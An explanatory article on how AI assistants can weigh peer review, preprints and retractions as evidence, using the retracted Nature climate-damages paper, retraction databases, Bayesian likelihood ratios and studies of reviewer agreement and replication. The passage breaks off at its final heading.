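# How AI assistants should weigh preprints, retractions and peer review status as evidence

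## Papers, their status, and how an AI assistant meets them

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that answers questions in ordinary language. Many of these questions are about research, such as whether a drug works, how fast the ice sheets are melting, or what a warmer climate will cost. The answers come directly or indirectly from scientific papers, which have been checked to very different degrees. Some passed peer review at a journal. Others are preprints, which are drafts that their authors posted online. A small number were published in journals that later retracted them.

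A paper's status is what is on record about it apart from its content, such as whether other researchers reviewed it, where it appeared, and whether the journal has since corrected or retracted it. An assistant can use status as a clue to whether a claim is true, just as a reader might trust a medical journal over a blog. How much weight status deserves depends partly on how a paper acquires it and how much of that record reaches the assistant along with the paper.

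### From manuscript to retraction

Authors usually send a finished manuscript to a journal, whose editor asks a few researchers in the field to assess it. This is called peer review. The reviewers send comments, the authors revise, and the editor accepts or rejects the paper. In computer science, conferences often do the same job. Many authors also post the manuscript on a public server without journal peer review, and this version is called a preprint. After acceptance, the publisher edits and typesets the text and issues the version of record. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guideline from the American standards body for libraries and publishers, defines the version of record as the fixed text that a publisher formally declares published.

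A journal that finds an error after publication can publish a correction. If it has doubts it cannot yet settle, an editor can issue an expression of concern, which some publishers use only temporarily and others leave in place permanently. A retraction goes further by alerting readers to articles so flawed that "their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", in the definition that NISO takes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. COPE has since widened the grounds for retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, journals should also retract articles whose authorship nobody can verify, so a retraction does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown the finding to be wrong. The text normally stays online under the retraction notice.

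One climate paper went through most of these stages in under three years. *Nature* received the manuscript of *The economic commitment of climate change* on 25 January 2023 from Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They posted a preprint on Research Square that September, while the journal was still considering the paper. *Nature* accepted it in February 2024 and published it on 17 April. The published paper projected that within 26 years world income would be 19% lower than it would be without climate change, whatever happened to emissions, with a likely range of 11–29%. The preprint, which had the same title, gave the same estimate and range. The published text is more cautious in places. For instance, it adds that its comparison of damages with the cost of cutting emissions is not a formal cost–benefit analysis.

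Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that also keeps a database of retractions, reported that *Nature* corrected some rows of data in July 2024 because they gave decimals instead of percentage points. Two critiques followed in August 2025. One team found that anomalous figures for a single country, Uzbekistan, had inflated the result. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the anomaly to a currency conversion that used market exchange rates instead of purchasing power for the 1995–1999 figures, which created a false jump between 1999 and 2000. In the other critique, Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated its uncertainty because it did not properly allow for regions whose economies move together.

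The authors broadly agreed. On 6 August 2025 they posted *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) with a revised article, which lowered the central estimate from 19% to 17% and widened the likely range to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version for review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objections.

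### Who keeps the record

Responsibility for recording a retraction falls first on the publisher. Under NISO's voluntary guidelines, the publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF, add a running header with the date, link the article and the retraction notice to each other, and notify the databases that received the original.

Most papers carry a DOI, a permanent identifying code. Publishers register these codes with the non-profit Crossref and are supposed to register later changes to the paper too, but they have often failed to do so. When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database, its own records held about 14,000 retractions, while the database held 43,000 (Crossref, 2023). By 2026 the database held over 67,000, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Crossref now serves both sets of records through one open interface, where a program can look up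 a DOI, find any retraction on record, and see whether the publisher or Retraction Watch supplied it.

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. According to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the entry for a retracted article gains the phrase "Retraction in" and the label "Retracted Publication". The label is the same for honest error and misconduct. PubMed also links preprints to their journal versions, and these links have appeared in search results since June 2024, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Update* (2024).

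Retractions are marked less reliably on preprints. A publisher may not know where other copies of a paper are, and NISO asks it only to consider whether to tell the preprint server. infoDOCKET's *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022) carries the abstract of a study that checked three large servers against the Retraction Watch database and found 30 preprints with a retracted journal version. That is a small number, but the servers clearly noted the retraction for only 11 of them, and the retracting journal acknowledged the preprint in only one case.

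Even a conscientious institution can label a retracted paper inconsistently. PIK's repository lists its climate paper as Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), *The economic commitment of climate change [retracted]*, but the abstract below that title still gives the 19% figure without comment, and the publisher's PDF is still available from the record. Elsewhere on PIK's website, the first page of a copy of the article has the dates of receipt, acceptance and publication and a "Check for updates" link, but no mention of the retraction. A person might click the link, but a program that extracts the text gets only the words "Check for updates" from it.

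### In the training text

Developers train a large language model by having it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) throughout an enormous collection of documents. Each error leads to small adjustments in the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output. The trained model can reproduce many facts, but it has no copy of the original documents to consult, and its parameters don't change until the developers train it again. An assistant that answers without searching relies only on these parameters.

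This route conveys a paper's status poorly. Any copy of the climate paper that a developer collected in 2024 predates the retraction, as does the press coverage of its most quoted figure, a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Collecting again later may not fix this, because the retraction notice is a separate document and the old copies are still online.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models. About 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, were in the collection, and for 79% of those, nothing in it mentioned the retraction. The 79% is based on a sample of 145 papers that an AI model read, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this field, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Preparing papers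 for training can also remove much of the material around the main text, such as reference lists. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in the collection for a reference list and found one in only three of them.

In a separate test on corrections to European Union law, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as original text or official correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. The labels nearly gave the answer away, and the test covered only law, but the models seem to have lacked information about each passage's status more than the ability to use it. For retracted science, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*,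 found that three models without web access denied the retraction in over 80% of cases.

### In documents fetched for the question

Many assistants can also look things up, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the language model then answers from them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which the University of Iceland built to answer questions about the European Union from about 670 articles by experts.

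Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder turns each article into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors close together. When a question comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector too. A retrieval system finds the articles whose vectors are nearest to the question's and passes their text to the language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites those articles.

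A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the document's. The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors often hold about a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. If a question is at (0.8, 0.6) and a paper is at (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A paper on a neighbouring subject, at (0, 1), scores 0.6 and ranks lower.

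This calculation doesn't depend on whether either paper is right. The retracted *Nature* article and its preprint have nearly identical abstracts, so they will score almost the same on any question about the cost of climate change. The corrected version probably will too.

Nearness is an imperfect guide even to whether a paper is relevant to the question. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) gives the example of a claim about a gene variant and Alzheimer's disease. The test collection held five relevant papers, and a strong ranking model placed four of them in the top 16 but ranked the fifth 302nd. The fifth rose to 27th after a second model's estimate of whether each paper supported or contradicted the claim was added. This helps find evidence, but a fabricated paper can support a claim as clearly as an honest one. Deng and colleagues list credibility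 and outdated evidence as separate problems that still need work.

Einarsson and colleagues saw the effect in real answers. When their model searched the open web instead of the in-house articles, experts objected to at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency and fit to the topic did not show whether its sources were sound. The experts flagged the in-house articles far less often, and only for their age, because nobody had updated them since 2013. The questions concerned a referendum rather than laboratory findings, but similarity to a question doesn't measure a source's reliability in either case.

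The status information that comes with a fetched document depends on where the system fetched it. A PubMed entry includes the retraction label, but a bare PDF may have no status information. Many systems also cut papers into short passages before encoding them, so a passage from the middle of a paper is separated from the title page and any notice printed there, unless the designers store the status with every passage. Designers can also have the system check each DOI with Crossref before the model answers. That may not be enough for a preprint, because it has its own DOI and the retraction is linked to the journal version's DOI.

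### In a file from the user

People also give an assistant a paper and ask about its contents. The file reflects the paper's status on the day someone made it. A published PDF usually names the journal and the date, so the assistant can infer that the paper probably went through review. But if someone saved the climate paper in May 2024 and uploads it today, the document will look entirely in order. The accepted manuscript, which is the text before the publisher's editing and typesetting, may not name the journal at all, and a paragraph pasted into a chat window includes only its own words.

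If the file contains a DOI and the assistant can go online, it can look up the paper's current status. Otherwise, it should treat the lack of a notice in the file as only weak evidence that the paper's status hasn't changed. NISO gives a similar warning about the reasons for retraction. Legal restrictions can stop a publisher from naming misconduct, and people and machines may then wrongly conclude that nobody was concerned about it.

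### Three policies

The designers of an assistant could filter papers by status, admitting only those that have passed peer review and have not been retracted. This rule is simple, and anyone can check whether the assistant follows it. It would have excluded the climate paper's preprint in 2023, admitted the same 19% estimate in April 2024, and from December 2025 excluded both the retracted article and the revision, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

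Another policy is to ignore status and judge each paper by its methods, its data and its fit with other work. An assistant can then use a good preprint immediately, without giving a bad paper extra credit for appearing in a famous journal. But it also has to catch what reviewers missed. The climate paper contained one visible warning, a projected 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times what similar studies had estimated. The cause was in five years of Uzbek income data, and even a careful reading of the article's text would not have revealed it.

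The remaining option is to weight papers by status. An assistant can still use every paper, but how much each one counts depends on its record as well as its content. The assistant could report the 17% estimate with its wide range, and add that the revision was unreviewed and that the authors had retracted the original. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a penalty severe enough for invented data may be far too severe for a faulty currency conversion.

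## What a paper's status can and cannot tell about its claims

To weight papers by status, an assistant's designers need at least a rough idea of how much a claim's probability should change when the assistant learns that the paper behind it passed peer review, failed it, or never went through it. Probability theory has a standard method for calculating this.

### Status as evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 40% therefore means odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

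posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

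Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the claims in a field's new papers are true, and that journals accept 60% of the papers with true claims and 40% of the papers with false ones. Out of 1,000 papers, journals accept 240 of the 400 with true claims and 240 of the 600 with false ones, so half of the accepted papers have true claims. The formula gives the same answer. The prior odds are 400/600, or about 0.67, and the ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying them gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%.

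The journals reject 160 papers with true claims (40% of those papers) and 360 with false ones (60%). The likelihood ratio for a known rejection is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so learning that a paper was rejected lowers the probability that its claim is true from 40% to 31%.

A claim's probability before review matters as much as the evidence that passing review provides. If passing review multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5, a claim that starts at 5% only reaches about 7%, so a very surprising result is still improbable after it passes.

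### Why "unreviewed" is weaker than "rejected"

An assistant rarely learns that a journal has rejected a paper. It usually finds a preprint with no journal version. Some of these preprints have failed review, but many are too new to have been through it.

Suppose the same field has posted 1,000 preprints. Journals have decided on 200 of them at the rates above, accepting 96, and have not yet decided on the other 800. The 96 accepted preprints now have a reviewed version. The other 904 look unreviewed, and 352 of them (39%) are right. In the formula, a paper with a true claim looks unreviewed with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, and a paper with a false claim with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The ratio is 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96. This evidence justifies lowering belief by only one point, but an assistant that treated every unreviewed preprint as a rejected one would lower it by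 nine.

The size of the discount depends on how many of the preprints are still waiting for a decision:

| Preprints with no decision yet | Likelihood ratio for "unreviewed" | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.96 | 39% |
| 50% | 0.88 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 34% |
| 0% | 0.67 | 31% |

An assistant can use a preprint's age to help judge whether it failed peer review. A preprint posted last month deserves almost no discount, while one with no journal version after four years deserves more. This depends on the field, because some authors never submit to a journal. The philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) note in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* that in parts of mathematics and physics, uploading a paper counts as publishing it for most purposes, so an old preprint there may never have failed peer review.

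Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. If they try up to three journals, and each decides independently at the rates above, 94% of papers with true claims eventually get in, but so do 78% of those with false claims. The ratio for acceptance somewhere is then only 1.2, which raises belief to 44% instead of 50%. Three rejections in a row would lower it to 16%. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026), a simulation of how researchers choose where to submit, includes a journal that accepts everything, so acceptance there has a ratio of exactly 1. Heesen and Bright likewise argue that there are too many journals, with standards that vary too much, for acceptance somewhere to be very informative. The name of the journal is therefore more informative than the fact that a paper passed review.

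### How far to trust the source

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from the word of others, have modelled how a source's reliability affects the weight of its reports. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and that the listener doesn't know which. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the probabilities. If a journal is the source and acceptance is its positive report, they become:

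P(accept | true) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(accept | false) = (1 − r) × a

Here r is the probability that the source is reliable, and a is how often a source that reports at random gives a positive report. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the results are 0.6 and 0.4, which match the rates in the example. Those journals' decisions are no more informative than judging one paper in five perfectly and tossing a coin for the rest.

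A stricter journal, with a lowered to 0.1 and r still at 0.2, accepts 28% of papers with true claims and 8% of those with false ones. Acceptance is then 3.5 times as likely for a paper with a true claim, so it raises belief in the claim from 40% to 70%. Rejection lowers belief only to 34%, because this journal turns down most papers of either kind.

Under the model, the assistant also revises its trust in the source. If a journal with r = 0.2 accepts a claim that had a 5% chance of being true, the claim's probability rises to 7%, but the probability that the journal is reliable falls from 20% to about 2%. That drop is reasonable if the 5% estimate was well founded. If the assistant was wrong to find the claim so improbable, it will lose trust in a journal for correctly accepting the claim.

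Merdes and colleagues tested this kind of learning in simulations where a source made ten reports on a claim. Agents that adjusted their trust as they went were barely more accurate than agents that kept it fixed at about two-thirds. With no prior information about the claim, none of them learned to recognise a source that consistently lied. Merdes and colleagues conclude that agents using these models cannot establish a source's reliability without a record of how often it has been right, like the one a pregnancy test's makers can collect. An assistant should therefore base its weights for journals on measured outcomes, such as whether findings replicate, and not on how well a journal's papers agree with what the assistant already believes.

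Other assumptions produce quite different ratios. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) has an example in which 20% of papers are good and one favourable review raises a paper's chance of being good to 50%, which implies a ratio of 4. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) uses real data from 2014, when the organisers of NIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Its model assumes that committees reject every inadequate paper and accept each adequate one with the same probability. The model fits best if 56% of submissions were adequate and committees accepted 40% of those. A rejection then has a ratio of 0.6 and lowers the chance that a paper is adequate from 56% to 43%. But these figures depend on the assumption about inadequate papers, and the data fit any share of adequate papers from 34% to 83%.

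Journals also favour positive results, which changes how strongly a published finding counts as evidence. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models this effect. To take invented numbers again, suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If journals publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten, 98% of the published tests of a true claim are positive, compared with 34% for a false claim. Among published tests, the ratio for a positive result is therefore only 2.8, and a reader who ignores the missing negatives will be far too confident.

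### True, sound, and worth acting on

Reviewers judge whether a paper's data, methods and reasoning support its conclusion, but the example treats journals as though they judged whether the conclusion is true. A sound paper can still be wrong, for example because of an unlucky sample, and an unsound one can be right or nearly right. The retracted climate paper contained a serious data error, yet its authors' revised central estimate was only two points lower.

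In *Peer Review and Publication*, the philosopher Haack (2007) takes the classic rationale for review from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1946 that referees guard a minimum standard by keeping out unsound or irrelevant work, a much more modest aim than certifying truth. Haack adds that reviewers and editors care about whether a paper is interesting, readable and suitable for the journal.

This weakens the link between review and truth. Suppose the 60% and 40% acceptance rates apply to sound and unsound papers, and that 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones come from sound papers. Journals then accept 54% of the papers with true claims and 50% of those with false ones. The ratio is 1.08, so passing review raises belief in a claim from 40% to only 42%.

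Acceptance by a journal can be evidence that a paper is sound without being evidence that its claim is true, even when soundness makes the claim more likely. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives an example with cards. Learning that a drawn card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, which would prove that it is an ace. But the probability of an ace is still one in thirteen, because half the aces are black, as are half the cards. Similarly, if editors choose the more surprising of two equally sound papers, and surprising claims are more often false, acceptance could leave the claim no more likely to be true. Roche's result implies that acceptance does support the claim if, once we know whether the paper is sound, acceptance doesn't make the claim less likely.

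Whether to act on a claim is a separate question, because it also depends on the consequences of being wrong. American courts faced these questions in *Daubert*, in which two families sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea, over their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts disagreed after reanalysing some of the published data, but the lower courts excluded their reanalyses because they had not been published or peer reviewed.

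The Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote that publication in a reviewed journal was "a relevant, though not dispositive, consideration" and told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. On this view, judges assess soundness and leave the truth of the claim to the trial. According to Haack, the appeals court conceded in 1995 that publication was no guarantee, but ruled against the families again, noting that none of their experts had published work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

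### When someone has checked the work

Status is useful mainly because reviewers have looked at things that the reader hasn't. Once someone has checked those things directly, status adds less. In probability theory, the check is said to screen off the status:

P(true | check, status) = P(true | check)

This holds exactly if a paper's status bears on the truth only through what the check covers. Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting that condition. If a computer has verified every step, and the formal statement matches the theorem, a journal's acceptance adds no further reason to believe the theorem. Similarly, once critics had traced the climate paper's result to the figures for Uzbekistan, *Nature*'s acceptance was no longer a reason to trust those figures.

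An assistant that overlooks screening off will count the same evidence twice. Suppose a check of the data and code has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises belief in a claim from 40% to 86%. Multiplying the odds by another 1.5 because the paper passed review would raise belief to 90%. If the reviewers noticed only strengths that the check also found, the extra four points would be unjustified.

Most checks on a paper are partial, so its status usually still provides some evidence. Rerunning a paper's code can show that it produces the published numbers, but not that the data are real. An experienced reviewer may know of a contrary result that the paper doesn't mention. But there are problems that neither reviewers nor a careful assistant can find in the text. Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist who studied scientific fraud and concluded that reading a paper is "neither a replication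 nor a lie-detecting device".

### The case for a discount, premise by premise

The argument for discounting unreviewed papers has three premises: that papers that pass review are more likely to be correct, that an assistant can identify a paper's review status more reliably than it can judge the paper's quality, and that the discount does little harm.

Blackmun gives the usual reason for thinking that peer review tracks truth, which is that scrutiny by other scientists makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw in the methods. Heesen and Bright reply that the evidence for this is poor. They cite a top medical journal whose reviewers agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance, and research that found papers in prestigious journals were no more methodologically sound than others.

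Reviewers' verdicts can be informative even when they agree little more often than chance. Two independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time will agree only 52% of the time, yet each verdict still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A majority of three such reviewers is right 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75%, which gives ratios of about 1.8 and 3. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) uses this result, the Condorcet jury theorem, to argue that open review by many readers would sort papers better than closed review by a few. The argument assumes that reviewers do better than chance and roughly agree on what makes a paper good, though a paper that is good by their standards may still be false. The theorem also requires the reviewers' judgements to be independent.

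If Arvan and colleagues are right, some preprints have had better scrutiny than many journal articles. They describe a "theory of everything" that a physicist outside academia posted in 2007. Physicists discussed it on blogs and in further preprints, and came to agree that it was flawed. In 2012, a well-known mathematician posted about 500 pages claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Other mathematicians publicly identified potential flaws, but a journal accepted the work in 2020. An assistant that looked only at status would have trusted the second more because it had passed review, and would have missed the public criticism of both.

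Heesen and Bright's larger aim is to abolish review before publication. Review could be informative and still not be worth the time it takes, so whether to abolish it is a separate question from how much an assistant should learn from a paper having passed review. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a reply to them, objects that they ignore the downsides of changing the system and the ways review before publication may help to avoid bias, but these objections don't settle how much an assistant should learn either.

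**An assistant can determine a paper's status more reliably than its quality**, because looking up a DOI is much easier than judging an unfamiliar experiment. Heesen and Bright accept that peer review helps outsiders here, since it means that at least one fairly disinterested expert found the paper worth publishing. However, the assistant often doesn't have the record, as with the models that denied most retractions when they could not search the web. Even an accurate label of "reviewed" covers both demanding journals and ones that accept nearly anything. Haack criticises courts for seldom asking what publication meant in the case before them, and an assistant that gave every reviewed paper the same extra weight would make the same mistake.

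This premise also compares two abilities, so it can be true in one subject and false in another. A paper's status is less useful to a model that can check the proof or run the code than to one reading a clinical trial with private patient data. Designers could test this by measuring how well a model predicts which findings hold up, with and without the status labels.

Discounting a preprint for being unreviewed does little harm when the likelihood ratio is 0.96, which lowers belief by one percentage point. A strict filter does much more harm. In the example, it would remove all 904 unreviewed preprints, including 352 of the field's 400 true claims, and half of the 96 remaining papers would still be wrong.

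Blackmun acknowledged that some propositions are "too particular, too new, or of too limited interest to be published", and that any screening of evidence by judges will sometimes keep real insights from a jury. He accepted this because courts must settle disputes quickly and finally, whereas scientists can keep revising their conclusions. An assistant may also have to answer at once, but it can state its uncertainty and change its answer later, so it has less reason to exclude a doubtful paper altogether.

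Peer review also causes delay. Heesen and Bright point out that while a paper waits for review, other researchers can't build on it and may waste time repeating the work. Preprints largely removed that wait, and an assistant that filters them out would bring it back for everyone who relies on its answers.

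## Peer review and preprints compared

The 60% and 40% acceptance rates used so far are invented. Measuring the real rates would mean finding out which claims in a large set of submitted papers are true, which can take decades. Researchers have instead measured parts of the problem by counting the errors reviewers notice, sending the same paper to two committees, repeating published studies, and comparing preprints with their journal versions.

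### Planted errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, by deliberately putting errors into papers. Over the course of the study, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups received some training during the study, but it made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

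Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, together they would notice 64% of the errors and miss about three of the nine. Three real reviewers would probably miss more, because some errors are easier to spot and reviewers tend to find the same ones. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. A favourable review may therefore only mean that the reviewer missed the problem.

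These were also errors that a careful reader could find in the text, unlike the fault in the climate paper's figures for Uzbekistan. An assistant that can read a paper's methods section shouldn't skip it just because reviewers have already read it.

### Two committees, one paper

Whether a paper is accepted also depends on who reviews it. In a 2014 experiment at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and disagreed about 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers.

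Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated 10% of submissions at random without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers in the analysis, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%. In some of the disagreements, one committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. Counting those as agreement lowers the figure to 16%.

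The result that drew the most attention was that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review. In the same data, a given committee had a 23% chance of accepting a paper before any verdict was known. That chance rose to 49% if the other committee had accepted the paper and fell to 15% if it had rejected it. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, meaning that a committee was about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that a second committee would accept as one that the second committee would reject.

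That is stronger evidence than the invented ratio of 1.5, but only about another committee's opinion. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees choosing papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

They also estimated how much of a reviewer's score other reviewers would share. Their model splits each score into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's severity + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

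The estimated variances, based on about 6,000 scores, were 1.28 for the part of the score that reviewers share, 0.24 for differences in their severity, and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once the differences in severity are removed, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the remaining variance. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, this much personal opinion made two committees disagree about nearly 40% of the papers that each accepted. The observed figure of about half is within the margin of error.

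The committees seem to have disagreed mostly about merit. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw, and only four of the 203 disputed papers were rejected for such a flaw. If an assistant did learn that NeurIPS had rejected a paper, it would have little reason to think the paper's claims were wrong.

Cortes and Lawrence then followed up on the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but struggled to identify strong ones. Citations measure attention more than truth, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. Still, one rejected paper received more citations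 than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Grades above the threshold

Reviewers appear to have particular trouble ranking papers that are already good enough to publish. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed some of the same papers. Of these, one committee picked 29 for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Biomedicine has a much larger set of ratings. On the website H1 Connect, invited experts recommend published papers and rate them as good, very good or exceptional. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 of these ratings, given by 12,649 experts to 193,128 papers, to find out how much of the variation came from differences between papers and how much from differences between experts.

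In Ward and colleagues' simplest model, 26% of the variation came from how generous each expert was and 18% from the papers. When they added the journal to a model of this kind, it accounted for 5%, and the papers' share fell to 10%. Their most detailed model also allowed experts to value different things, such as novelty or usefulness for teaching. Experts then accounted for 61%, and papers and journals together for 7%. Most of the 61% came from differences in what the experts valued. That part almost vanished when Ward and colleagues shuffled the papers' attributes at random, so the model's flexibility is unlikely to explain it.

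These figures don't show that experts can't tell sound research from unsound, because the experts chose which papers to rate, journals had already published all of them, and the scale had no grade for a bad paper. Each paper also received only about 1.2 ratings on average, which makes it hard to separate the paper's effect on its score from the rater's, although the pattern held when Ward and colleagues kept only papers with at least two ratings. The finding does suggest that an assistant comparing reviewed papers should give little weight to small differences in prestige among respectable journals.

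### Whether reviewed findings hold up

Agreement between reviewers is only indirect evidence that they are right. A better test is replication, which means repeating a published study with new data. The largest recent replication effort in the social and behavioural sciences is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA and coordinated with help from the non-profit Center for Open Science.

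In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. Counting each paper once, 49% replicated by the usual standard, meaning the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

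Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures of replication success, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the measure, so we can't conclude that half of the claims are false. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter. Methods that combined the two studies and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, though the effect was usually closer to the replication's size. The sample is also not quite random, because researchers drew the papers at random but could replicate only those for which they had the resources and a willing team, and they tested only positive results.

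All 164 papers had appeared in journals, so the 49% replication rate covers only accepted claims. There is no matching figure for rejected ones, so an assistant can't tell how strongly acceptance counts as evidence. Acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 if 40% of submitted claims would have replicated, but only 1.04 if 48% would have, in which case the reviewers contributed almost nothing. An assistant can still sensibly start from SCORE's result and assume that a single positive finding in a social science journal has roughly an even chance of replicating, and that its effect is probably smaller than the paper reports.

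The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes other parts of the programme, which used the original data. Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Researchers reran the analysis for 143 papers and got approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same result for 54%. When the authors had shared both data and code, the figures rose to 91% and 77%. In a separate test of 100 papers, at least five independent analysts per paper chose their own methods to answer the same question with the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

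Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data since 2018, but passing review still doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the results. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because the steps between the two were often hard to reconstruct.

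SCORE also asked people to predict which findings would replicate. Two groups using different methods were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. Every paper was peer reviewed, so they must have relied on something else about the paper or the claim. Three automated systems did not predict replication consistently. SCORE began in 2019, so the systems' results are weak evidence about current language models, but they are a reason to test a model's judgement before letting it override a paper's status.

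### From preprint to journal article

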